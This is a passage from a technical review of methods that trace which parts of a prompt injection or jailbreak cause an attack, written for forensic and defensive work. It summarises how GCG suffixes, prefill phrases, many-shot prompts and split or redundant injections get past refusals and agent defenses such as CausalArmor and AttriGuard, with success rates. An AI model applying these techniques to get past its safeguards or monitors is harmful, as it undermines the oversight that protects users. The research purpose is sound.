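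Because of these interactions, the ranking of the components depends on the test. Adding A alone to the core has the smallest effect of the three (0.136), but removing A from the full injection has the largest, lowering the rate by 0.325, compared with 0.092 for C and 0.044 for B. The Shapley values, with the core always present, are 0.26 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.15 for C.

These figures are rough. The researchers tried several variants of each component, with three prompts per variant, and the table gives the best variant in each group, which favors lucky results. For the two strongest variants of the core with A, the standard deviations across the three prompts were 0.175 and 0.142. The rate of 0.260 could therefore have a standard error of about 0.10, and the apparent interaction between A and B is only 0.142.

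The choice of scale also matters. If effects add on the log-odds scale that ContextCite uses, the expected rate for A and B is 0.51, close to the measured 0.576. The other two pairs show larger gaps. The expected rate is 0.48 for A and C, against a measured 0.624, and 0.53 for B and C, against a measured 0.343.

All of these rates come from GPT-4o. On the same GitHub tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 followed a plainer injection, written without the four-part template, 99.5% of the time. Supporting components could raise that rate by at most half a percentage point.

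### Optimized suffixes

GCG, the automated search described earlier, produces short suffixes in which most tokens contribute to the attack, unlike long injections with parts that have no effect.

*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gave each token in a suffix a weight between 0 and 1 that scaled the token's vector. The search adjusted these weights while choosing the tokens, with a small penalty on the total weight. It then deleted tokens whose weights fell below a threshold, but undid a deletion if the attack's loss rose.

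About 83% of the tokens had a high impact. The method deleted an average of 7.5% of the tokens in 30-token suffixes, or about two tokens, and 4.1% in 20-token suffixes, or less than one. It deleted only 2.4% and 3.5% of the tokens in 30-token suffixes from two improved versions of GCG. The largest reduction was from 30 tokens to 18. The average success rate for 30-token GCG suffixes was 81% without the deletions and 78% with them, a difference within the margin of error. The averages suggest that the suffixes contain little redundancy, although Mu and colleagues describe the results as evidence of it.

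The experiment doesn't show how much of a finished suffix an investigator could delete. The search kept changing the remaining tokens, which could make up for the deleted ones, so a finished suffix may stop working after fewer deletions. But the method also restored tokens whenever the loss rose, even if the attack would still have worked without them. The tests used 50 harmful requests and three older models, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrases.

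Optimized tokens don't have to be at the end of a prompt. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tried five optimized tokens at every possible place in each of 50 harmful prompts, one place at a time, on Llama-2-7B. The best place, measured by the attack's loss, varied from prompt to prompt and was never the end. If each prompt had 15 equally good places, the end would be the best place in only about three of the 50 by chance. So the result shows that the end isn't especially good, but is weaker evidence that it is bad.

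Jeong and colleagues also found that spreading the tokens over several well-chosen places raised attack success by 14% on average across several models and versions of GCG. Such an attack has no suffix to remove, so an investigator may have to treat each token as a separate piece.

### The opening words of a reply

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, and the model can be made to continue from there. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that this worked on every recent open-weight model it tested. On most of them, it almost always succeeded when the attacker could try all of the study's openings.

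A payload can be just a few words. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a short phrase of agreement cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 100% to 15% on Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model. Six different phrases lowered the refusal rate to between 0% and 37%, so the attack doesn't depend on one exact wording.

Kwon also looked for the part of the reply in which the attack takes hold. The experiment strengthened an internal signal linked to harmful requests at different positions in the reply, in a window covering the forced words and the next 18 tokens:

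| Where the signal was stronger | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| First half of the window | 42% |
| Whole window | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

Adding a random signal of the same size across the reply restored refusal in about 14% of cases, so part of the 42% may come from the disturbance itself. The difference between the two halves still suggests that the outcome depends on a stretch of early tokens, not just the first one. This experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and that stretch may differ in larger models.

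*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) calls such a stretch a critical window and gives a general theory of why generative models have such windows. Suppose a model has written a story about a cat. If someone cuts the story after the first mention of the cat and has the model finish it again, the new version will probably still be about a cat, but if they cut it earlier, it may be about a dog.

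An investigator can use the same procedure on an attack. In the parrot example, they would keep the first *k* tokens of the play, generate the rest many times, and record how often "Pwned" appears for each *k*. A sharp rise marks the point where the model became much more likely to produce the forbidden word, but it doesn't identify the part of the prompt responsible. Li and colleagues discuss jailbreaks as an application of their theory, but their experiments on language models covered structured text, mathematics and reasoning.

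### Written jailbreaks

In ordinary-language jailbreaks, one component can account for much of the success, but the others may help or hurt depending on the model. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a jailbreak that surrounds a harmful request with four components: a fictional setting, some harmless questions, a demand about the answer's structure and a demand about its wording. They removed one component at a time and ran 32 requests, 25 times each, in Chinese and English. The table gives the change in success rate after each removal, for Chinese / English.

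| Removed component | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | −0.09 / −0.23 | −0.24 / −0.27 | +0.17 / −0.23 | −0.25 / −0.27 |
| Harmless questions | −0.07 / −0.10 | −0.03 / −0.01 | +0.10 / 0.00 | −0.09 / −0.04 |
| Answer structure | −0.18 / −0.17 | −0.45 / −0.45 | −0.42 / −0.31 | −0.60 / −0.50 |
| Answer wording | +0.17 / +0.03 | −0.16 / −0.23 | +0.04 / −0.17 | −0.15 / −0.26 |

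The demand about structure helped the attack on every model in both languages. The other three components also helped, because they succeeded 16–48% of the time without it, while the bare request succeeded at most 15% of the time.

The demand about wording helped the attack on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max but hindered it on GPT-4o in Chinese, where removing the demand raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.56. An investigator who minimizes this jailbreak on GPT-4o would probably discard a component that matters on Qwen-Max. The smaller changes in the table may be due to chance, since the test used only 32 requests and repeated runs of the same request tend to have similar results.

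The components also interact. On Qwen-Max in Chinese, the losses from the four separate removals add up to 1.09, but the full jailbreak raised the success rate by only 0.88 over the bare request, so the sum includes some of the loss more than once.

The structure demand mattered partly because of how human reviewers judged success. They counted a reply as a success only if it contained concrete harmful content, so refusals and vague answers both counted as failures. The demand may have made the model less likely to refuse or made its answers more detailed, and the success rate doesn't separate these effects.

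### Many-shot attacks

Many-shot jailbreaks are designed to spread their effect across many examples. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers requests it should refuse, then adds the real request. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, and with enough of these examples they may answer the real request too. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) credits Anil and colleagues with identifying the attack in 2024 on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and others.

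*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) treats each example as evidence. The model starts with log-odds that favor a safe reply, and every harmful example shifts them toward a harmful reply. Similar examples partly repeat each other, so their combined effect is less than the sum of their separate effects.

Some invented numbers show why this is a problem for localization. Suppose the log-odds of success start at −5 and each of 100 examples independently adds 0.1. The full attack then succeeds 99.33% of the time. Without any one example, it succeeds 99.26% of the time, and an investigator would need more than 200,000 runs of each version to detect the drop reliably. Occlusion would therefore score every example close to zero, even though removing any 50 of them would lower the success rate to 50%. A linear model fitted to the log-odds could recover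 the correct weights, but they would all be equal because this attack has no small payload.

Experiments suggest that the examples may matter less than this theory implies. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Success depended mainly on the prompt's length, not the number of examples. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models, where even meaningless filler text worked.

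If an attack depends on the prompt's length, deletion and masking can give opposite results. Deleting half of the examples shortens the prompt and may weaken the attack, while replacing them with filler of the same length may not.

However, the main experiments combined the filler with an instruction designed to weaken the model's refusals. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) also found that filler related to the harmful request worked much better on Llama-3.1-8B than random web code.

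The effect of a many-shot attack is spread across its examples. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that harmful examples push the model's internal state further from refusal as their number grows, but that adding a single fixed example of safe behavior at the end of the prompt still reduced attack success substantially.

### Are longer attacks stronger?

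Longer attacks are not reliably stronger. In *LARGO* (2025), the success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 13% with 50-token suffixes to 65% with 300-token suffixes. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) used a different search method on Gemma-7B and got its best results with 25 tokens and its worst with 60. The longest suffixes often made the model answer an unrelated question. Longer suffixes may also do worse when the number of search steps is fixed, because the search has more tokens to optimize.

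Suffixes made the same way can also differ greatly in strength. Ben-Tov and colleagues generated their 1,200 suffixes with the same settings, optimizing each for a single harmful request, and some worked on many more requests than others. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) found that training a model to resist suffixes of 20 or 30 tokens also made it much more resistant to longer ones, which suggests that long and short suffixes work in similar ways.

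Kim and colleagues found that the success of many-shot attacks peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt got longer, and rose again near the maximum length. *PANDAS* (2025) tested five open models and found no consistent gain from adding more examples.

Longer jailbreaks may also produce worse answers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using harmless science questions. Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This result doesn't measure how often the jailbreaks get past a refusal.

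### Evidence by type of attack

| Attack | Is the payload a small share of the input? | Is the effect concentrated within the attacker's text? | Strength of evidence | Main models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in a long document | Yes, often under 1% | Sometimes, depending on the model and task | Strong on share, limited on concentration | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 |
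| Four-component injection | Not measured | Only partly, since the components interact | Weak: best observed rates, few prompts | GPT-4o |
| Optimized suffix | Not necessarily, since the request is also short | No, most tokens contribute | Moderate, but only on older models | Llama-2-7B and 13B, Vicuna-7B |
| Forced opening of a reply | Usually, since a few words are enough | Not tested word by word, but the effect takes hold early in the reply | Strong that a few words suffice, limited on the window | Qwen2.5-1.5B to 7B, Phi-3 3.8B and 14B, SmolLM2-1.7B |
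| Written jailbreak | No, it can fill most of the message | Partly, with one component important on every model | Moderate: one jailbreak, 32 requests | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen-Max |
| Many-shot attack | No | No, it is spread across many examples or depends on length | Moderate that it is spread out, conflicting on why | Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5 |

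## Tracing an agent's harmful action to its source

An agent is a model that works in steps. At each step it reads the context so far, may write out some reasoning, and then calls a tool or replies to the user. Any tool result is added to the context for the next step. In an attack on an agent, the parts of the input to examine are the user's request, the tool results and any stored memories, and the outcome to explain is an action, such as sending a payment or an email.

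A harmful action can come many steps after the text that caused it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a code repository. An instruction on the website gets the agent to register an attacker's access key and, after more work on the user's task, to clear its own memory. An investigator who notices the cleared memory and traces only that action may find the website but miss the key, which still works. The investigator therefore needs to find the whole chain of harmful actions as well as the text that started it.

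An action can also have more than one source. For example, a payment's recipient may come from the user and its account number from a tool. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), the auditor therefore asks a specific question, such as which policy an action followed or where one of its parameters came from, and the method searches for the earlier steps that contain the answer.

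### Replaying a recorded run

An investigator can test a suspected cause by returning to a point in a recorded run, changing something and letting the agent continue. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes the starting point for such a test in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tool environments. The researchers replay the recorded tool calls up to the first step at which the agent can see the injected text, and check that the rebuilt prompt matches the logged one exactly. They then run the agent from that point to the end many times.

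For the full input, *v* is the share of continuations in which the agent obeys the injection. Deleting one tool result and repeating the process would give that result's occlusion score over the rest of the run. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it does need a copy of the environment, because replaying a payment through a real bank, for example, would send the money again.

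Replay can also test steps instead of text. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. The steps after it are also regenerated, so the outcome may change for reasons unrelated to the resampled step. The method includes a rule to handle this, which its developer checked on synthetic cases.

*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for ordinary agent failures, has a language model propose several corrected versions of a step and reruns the later steps after each one. The step scores 1 if any version leads to success and 0 otherwise, so an irrelevant step can score 1 by luck. If reruns succeed 20% of the time whatever the correction, five proposals give an irrelevant step a 67% chance of scoring 1. Rerunning the later steps equally often with the original step unchanged would show how much of the score is due to luck.

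Task success is a poor measure of whether an action changed. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded runs just before an important action, had three open models generate that action again, and replayed the original later steps. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the run still passed the benchmark's task check even though the new action had a different immediate effect. In 22 of those 23, the model called the intended tool, so comparing tool names would also have missed the change.

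### Comparing each tool result with the user's request

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply occlusion while the agent is running. Their system checks each privileged action, meaning one that writes, sends or executes something. If *C* is the context and *Y* is the text of the proposed action, the score of a piece *X* is

Δ(*X*) = [log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*)] / |*Y*|

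where |*Y*| is the number of tokens in *Y*. Dividing by the length makes scores comparable between short and long actions. The user's request *U* is one piece, and each tool result *S* is another. CausalArmor flags a tool result if

Δ(*S*) > Δ(*U*) − τ

With the default of τ = 0, it flags any tool result that supports the action more than the user's request does. With a larger τ, it flags more tool results.

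To see how this works with some invented numbers, suppose a user asks for a summary of a page about a meeting, and the page tells the agent to message "Pwned!" to the whole team. The context also contains a calendar entry. The agent proposes a message call that is 20 tokens long:

| Context | log *P*(*Y*) | Score of the missing piece |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −4 | |
| Without the user's request | −6 | 0.10 |
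| Without the page | −44 | 2.00 |
| Without the calendar entry | −5 | 0.05 |

CausalArmor flags the page because 2.00 is greater than 0.10. It does not flag the calendar entry. If the user had instead asked the agent to message the team with the meeting time from the page, removing the request might lower the log-probability to −50, and removing the page might lower it to −24. The scores would be 2.3 for the request and 1.0 for the page, so CausalArmor would flag nothing.

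After flagging a tool result, the system has another model remove any instructions from it. The system also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the result, and the agent then chooses its action again. Without this blanking, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. The reasoning can repeat an injected instruction, which gives the agent a second copy to follow. An investigator who deletes only the original tool result from a recorded run may therefore see no change in the agent's action.

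Many commercial services don't provide the probabilities, so a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, calculates them. The table gives results on AgentDojo for three models from 2025. The attack success rates cover AgentDojo's standard attack and two new ones. PromptArmor, included for comparison, is a defense that has a language model clean every tool result.

| Agent's model | Defense | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Time on ordinary tasks |
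|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 7.1–32.5% | 53.6% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 0–0.6% | 41.2% | 2.44 |
| | CausalArmor | 0.4–0.6% | 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 2.3–19.0% | 89.4% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 0% | 74.2% | 2.20 |
| | CausalArmor | 0–0.5% | 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 5.1–8.9% | 92.8% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 0.1–0.3% | 77.3% | 1.78 |
| | CausalArmor | 0–0.1% | 86.6% | 1.22 |

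CausalArmor stopped nearly all the attacks with less overhead than cleaning everything, but the two stronger models completed 6 to 7 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. These figures measure the whole defense, including the cleaning, so they are only indirect evidence that the flagged tool result was the injected one.

CausalArmor also has occlusion's problem with redundancy. If the calendar entry in the example contained the same instruction, removing the page might lower the log-probability only from −4 to −5. The page's score would then be 0.05, less than the request's 0.10, so the attack would go through.

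Kim and colleagues consider a different evasion, where the attacker splits an instruction across several tool results. They argue that some segment usually has to turn the preparation into a command, so influence tends to concentrate in that segment. This seems plausible for split instructions but doesn't help with complete copies of an instruction. They suggest scoring groups of segments, for example with Shapley values, as a possible remedy.

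### Rerunning the agent with weakened tool results

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keep the information in the tool results but try to take away its power to command. For each step at which the agent proposes a tool call, their system does the following:

1. A language model rewrites the tool results. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and direct address into reported statements. For example, a line telling the agent to send a report becomes a remark that, according to the text, someone ought to send it.
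2. The agent receives the user's request, its own past actions and the rewritten results, and proposes its next action again.
3. If the new proposal contains the same call with the same arguments, the original call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call fits the user's task. If the tool itself is missing from the new proposal, the system blocks the call.

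Keeping the agent's past actions fixed is important because small differences in planning would accumulate if the second run started from the beginning, and the two runs might then propose different calls for reasons unrelated to the attack.

In the four-piece example, the rewriting would weaken *a*, which tells the model to print Bob's favorite phrase, but leave the statements of the phrase in *b* and *c* largely intact. AttriGuard is therefore closer to a paraphrasing test than to a deletion test. Because it rewrites all the tool results together, a blocked call shows that some tool result was responsible but not which one. An investigator could identify it by rewriting one result at a time, although if two results contain the same instruction, rewriting only one may not stop the call.

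On 882 AgentDojo cases, AttriGuard reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.9% to 0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to 0% on Llama-3.3-70B. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 58% to 67% on Gemini but fell from 60% to 54% on Llama. The average time per task under attack rose from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama. CaMeL, a defense that plans the agent's calls before reading outside data, also stopped every attack, but it took 165 seconds per task on Gemini and 105 on Llama, and completed only 38% and 37% of ordinary tasks.

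In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker rewriting that turned structures into sentences but left direct address unchanged let 12% of attacks through. Running the agent only on the rewritten results, with no comparison, stopped every attack but lowered task completion from 71% to 62%, because the rewriting loses details the agent needs.

He and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which a search program was allowed 200 attempts at each of 61 cases and could use details of how the defense worked and which calls it blocked. They used the strictest rewriting, which also weakens the reasons a text gives for an action. The attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama, compared with 25% to 82% against the other defenses. Allowing 500 attempts on Gemini didn't raise the success rate against AttriGuard. The Gemini rate is based on only four successes in 61 cases,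 so its 95% Wilson interval runs from 3% to 16%.

All the successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website. A hint that the site had more information was enough. The agent could reasonably visit such a site while doing the user's task, so it still did so when the text contained no command.

### When legitimate data determines an action

The website attacks succeeded because influence and permission are different things. Ahad and colleagues use this distinction to argue more generally that strong influence from outside data is not proof of an attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The tool result has to influence the payment, since the agent can't pay without the number, but it doesn't change the user's choice to pay Alice.

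They built 24 matched cases to measure the effect on CausalArmor's score. In each case, the permission, the action and its arguments stayed the same, but the source of one value changed from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The measure was the request's score minus the tool result's, so a lower number makes the action look more like an attack. It fell in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 when Llama-3.3-70B calculated the scores and 1.01 when Gemma-3-12B did. Changing the action to an unauthorized one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, lowered it by only a further 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma.

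The score does contain information about attacks, but no threshold separated the two kinds of action well:

| Scoring model | Threshold | Authorized actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Default (τ = 0) | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No false alarms | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Default (τ = 0) | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No false alarms | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

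The researchers constructed these cases to expose the problem, so the false-alarm rates don't show how often it would occur in practice. They also had to reconstruct CausalArmor's score from the published description. However, they found the same pattern in ordinary benchmark tasks, where the user's request had the most influence in 75% of decisions when the user supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% when the agent had to look it up. That comparison is based on few decisions, and the interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points.

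AttriGuard also did poorly on the matched cases. In 240 runs of each kind, it blocked 47% of the authorized actions and 36% of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its judge model blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls that reached it, compared with 66% of the authorized ones. But fewer unauthorized calls reached it, because the rerun proposed exactly the same unauthorized call 138 times, and AttriGuard lets exact matches through. The experiment didn't establish why the rerun produced those calls.

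AttriGuard did better in complete runs. On 14 tasks with outside text that conflicted with the user's request, it reduced the unauthorized outcome from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. The agent went on to do what the user had asked in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized proposal, but in none of the nine cases where it blocked an authorized one.

A false alarm in CausalArmor leads to a rewrite that should preserve the account number, so the payment can still go ahead. AttriGuard could ask the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it, as He and colleagues suggest. They also exclude cases where the user hands over the whole decision, such as by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. In their view, the attribution is correct in such cases but can't show on its own whether the list is genuine.

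The objection is weaker after an incident, when the investigator already knows the action was unauthorized. Even then, the tool result that supplied a correct account number can score as high as the one that changed the recipient. The investigator has to check what each influential piece contributed and whether the user had left that choice open.

### Checking logged actions against the request

AgentTracer, from Yao and colleagues, looks for actions that the user didn't authorize. It works from the agent's logs and doesn't rerun the agent:

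1. The investigator supplies a suspicious action. AgentTracer finds it in the logs and selects the part between that action and the user request before it.
2. A language model reads the agent's recorded reasoning to work out what prompted each tool call. AgentTracer uses this to build a graph that links the request, the objects the agent handled (such as pages, emails and files) and the successful calls.
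3. AgentTracer works out what the request permits, with the help of a knowledge base covering 11 types of operation. For example, permission to send a file includes permission to find and read it.
4. It compares every call with those permissions and marks the call as misaligned if the action, its target or a condition such as the amount doesn't fit.
5. Starting from the suspicious action, it follows misaligned calls backward until there are no more. If the path begins at an outside resource, AgentTracer reports that resource as the source and the log line where it entered as the injection point. Otherwise, it doesn't attribute the action to an injection.

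In the software-release example, the cleared memory and the new access key might not share any data. The link between them can come from the agent's reasoning instead, so a method that follows only data from call to call could miss it.

The main comparison used 100 attack chains, averaging four harmful calls each, in logs that also contained 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. Coverage is the share of harmful calls that a method recovered, and path precision is the share of the calls it returned that were harmful.

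| Method | Correct injection point | Coverage | Path precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reading the logs directly | 70% | 46.22% | 50.98% |
| OpenClaw, reading the logs directly | 69% | 44.80% | 50.20% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 50.92% | 45.89% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 47.97% | 91.40% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88.28% | 75.41% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94.10% | 53.62% |
| ARGUS | 70% | 80.28% | 66.79% |
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88.07% | 93.18% |

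AgentArmor recovered more of the harmful calls, but almost half of what it returned was harmless. The researchers had to rebuild some of the competing methods from their descriptions, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. In a larger test on 600 logs, AgentTracer found the injection point 94.2% of the time, with a path precision of 93.6%.

The method depends heavily on the agent's recorded reasoning. When the researchers linked calls only by their order in time, accuracy on another 100 chains fell from 91% to 74%, and coverage from 90% to 59%. Some agents don't record their reasoning, and a model's written reasons may not be its real ones. AgentTracer partly guards against false reasons by matching each stated decision to a call the agent actually made, but a real call can still have a false explanation.

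On 100 logs without an attack, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5%) as misaligned. It also correctly marked 25 links where the agent had departed from the request. Neither kind of mark matters much unless a misaligned path connects the suspicious action to an outside resource.

Checking permissions answers part of the objection from Ahad and colleagues. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, AgentTracer allows the file to supply the payee and the amount but not to add new tasks. It would still accept a payment to an attacker who had changed the payee in the file. AgentTracer also infers its explanation from logs without testing it experimentally. An investigator with a copy of the environment could confirm the result by removing the reported text and replaying the run from the injection point.

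### What the model represents before it acts

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether small open models internally distinguish instructions from data. Their prompts contained the same command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", either as something the user wanted done or as part of a note to summarize. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values, to distinguish the two cases.

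The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It reached this score even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and the correct answer after training. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51.

They then tested whether changing this signal would change an action. They took pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and copied only the component of Qwen's internal values along the direction that separates instructions from data from one run into the other. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82–98% of cases, while copying everything except that component did so in only 4–7%.

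The signal was therefore readable at earlier layers than those where editing it had a strong effect. "Before" in the paper's title refers to depth in the network, not to earlier steps in the agent's run. A probe can thus show that a model represented some text as an instruction, but not that the text caused the action. The patching result also needs care, because both requests in each pair were genuine instructions but needed different tools, so the direction may carry other information that affects the choice of tool.

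A separate test used 96 AgentDojo runs on Qwen and a direction that separates runs where the agent was hijacked from runs where it resisted. Weakening the signal along that direction at the last token before the action lowered attack success from 84% to 31%. Weakening it at the injected text lowered attack success to 28%, while weakening it at a random token left it at 83%.

Editing a single position worked less well in longer runs, possibly because the injected text stays in the context, where the model can read it again at each step. With the edit at layer 24, attacks succeeded 25% of the time in one-step runs but 84% in runs of three or more steps. Editing the whole tool result at that layer brought the overall success rate down to 32%. A fixed edit also failed against adaptive attacks on Llama, which succeeded 26% of the time without it and 27% with it.

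## Using localization after an incident

In most of the experiments above, the researchers planted the attack themselves and had a complete record of the input. After a real incident, an investigator has to recover that record before using any of these methods. Someone may then close an account or delete a document based on the result, so a wrong answer can harm an innocent person.

An alert alone doesn't show that an attack worked. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for reconstructing how an organization used AI and what data the AI accessed. According to TechInformed, the playbook treats a "jailbreak detected" flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. The investigator should therefore start by identifying the output or action that needs explaining.

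### Preserving the evidence

The investigator needs an exact copy of the model's full input, in its original order, with the raw response, the model version and settings such as temperature. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition under the standards body OASIS Open, recommends logging prompts, responses, model versions, retrieved documents and tool calls. It also recommends copying the evidence before containing the attack, because resetting an agent's memory can destroy the text that caused the problem.

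The investigator should save the extracted text as well as the original files, because a person and a model can get different content from the same file. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) calls this a perception gap. For example, someone reading a PDF can't see white text on a white page, but a model that receives the extracted text can process it.

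Logs often lack the records investigators need. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) explain that developers may not foresee which records will matter, or may turn off detailed logging because of its cost or to protect privacy. In one of their cases, GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research summaries, had given a user false information. Its log was enough to rule out manipulated web pages and an answer the model had made up, which left the knowledge base as the likely source. However, the log didn't show which function call had loaded the poisoned file.

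The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside text, and the log ruled out only 377 of them. Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that links these calls to what the application was doing, such as searching its knowledge base. In eight attack incidents across five applications, an analyst using Origin narrowed the candidates to the one correct call. If the application logged that call's inputs, those inputs identify the exact file to remove. Otherwise, the developers at least learn where to add logging. Origin needs the source code and doesn't cover agents that choose their own next steps.

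### Reproducing the output

In ordinary software, an engineer can replay a failure, fix the code and replay it again. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents warns that this doesn't work for AI systems, because their outputs are probabilistic.

Repeated runs make it less likely that an investigator will miss an attack that works only some of the time. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, 20 runs have a 36% chance of producing no success, while 59 runs reduce that chance to 5%. By the same calculation, if 59 runs after a fix produce no success, the attack's true success rate is probably below 5%. Showing that it is probably below 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and no number of runs can prove that it is zero.

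An investigator may be unable to reproduce the attack if the provider has withdrawn the model. A newer version may resist the attack, so a failed replay on it doesn't show that the suspected text was harmless to the old one. The investigator can still search the text with a detector, read the logs or test a substitute model, but can't confirm the cause on the original model.

### Localizing and confirming

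The best method to start with depends on what the investigator can access:

| Access | Starting method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text the model read | PromptLocate | Misses false claims that contain no instruction |
| The text, the response and another model's weights | AttnTrace with a stand-in | The stand-in may work differently from the attacked model |
| Ability to run the attacked model | Keep-one, then delta debugging | Needs many runs if success is random |
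| Its output probabilities as well | TracLLM | Can fail if the payload has more parts than the search returns |
| Its weights | AttnTrace | Attention doesn't prove cause |

For an agent, the log-based method from Yao and colleagues can first narrow the search to one tool result.

The investigator should confirm the result of any localization method with two tests on the attacked model. Removing the identified text from the preserved input tests whether the attack works without it. Inserting that text into a clean document of the same kind tests whether it is enough to cause the attack. Each test needs a control, such as removing an unrelated passage of the same length or inserting a harmless one.

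The four-piece example shows why both tests are useful. Suppose a method returns only *a*, the instruction to print Bob's favorite phrase. Removing *a* stops the attack, but adding it to a clean page about a meeting does nothing, because that page doesn't state the phrase. The second test therefore shows the investigator that the method missed something. If the method had returned *a* and *b*, both tests would succeed, but neither would reveal *c*, the second statement of the phrase.

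### Tracing the text to an account

Jia and colleagues tested whether PromptLocate could identify who wrote malicious product reviews. For each of 30 products from a set of Amazon reviews, they took seven clean reviews and added an injection split across three consecutive reviews. The injection was meant to make a model's summary say the product was of poor quality. It worked for 30% of the products with the Combined Attack and 57% with NeuralExec.

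Each review was one piece, so finding the contaminated reviews was enough to identify the accounts. The table gives the share of clean reviews wrongly flagged, then the share of contaminated reviews missed.

| Method | Combined Attack | NeuralExec |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DataSentinel, one review at a time | 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.19 / 0.82 |
| Specially trained version, one review at a time | 0.44 / 0.32 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
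| PromptLocate | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.04 |

PromptLocate's error rates are low, but they come from a narrow test. The researchers used the same three malicious reviews for every product, so the result shows little about attacks with other wording. Malicious reviews were also unusually common, at three in ten. If only three of a product's 1,000 reviews were malicious, a false positive rate of 0.01 would lead an investigator to accuse about ten innocent reviewers along with the three attackers.

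Longer texts may produce many more false positives. When *AttnTrace* tested PromptLocate on documents averaging about 11,000 words, PromptLocate flagged about 1,173 tokens on average, of which 1,093 were clean. The detector had not been trained on long texts.

Methods that trace the output can also point to the wrong person. They may correctly find that an honest sentence influenced the answer, such as a fan page's statement of Bob's favorite phrase. Even a correctly identified injection leads only to an account. Someone else may have taken over that account, or its owner may have pasted the text without noticing a hidden instruction. Account records and the document's history are better evidence of who wrote the injection.

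### Finding copies and cleaning the data

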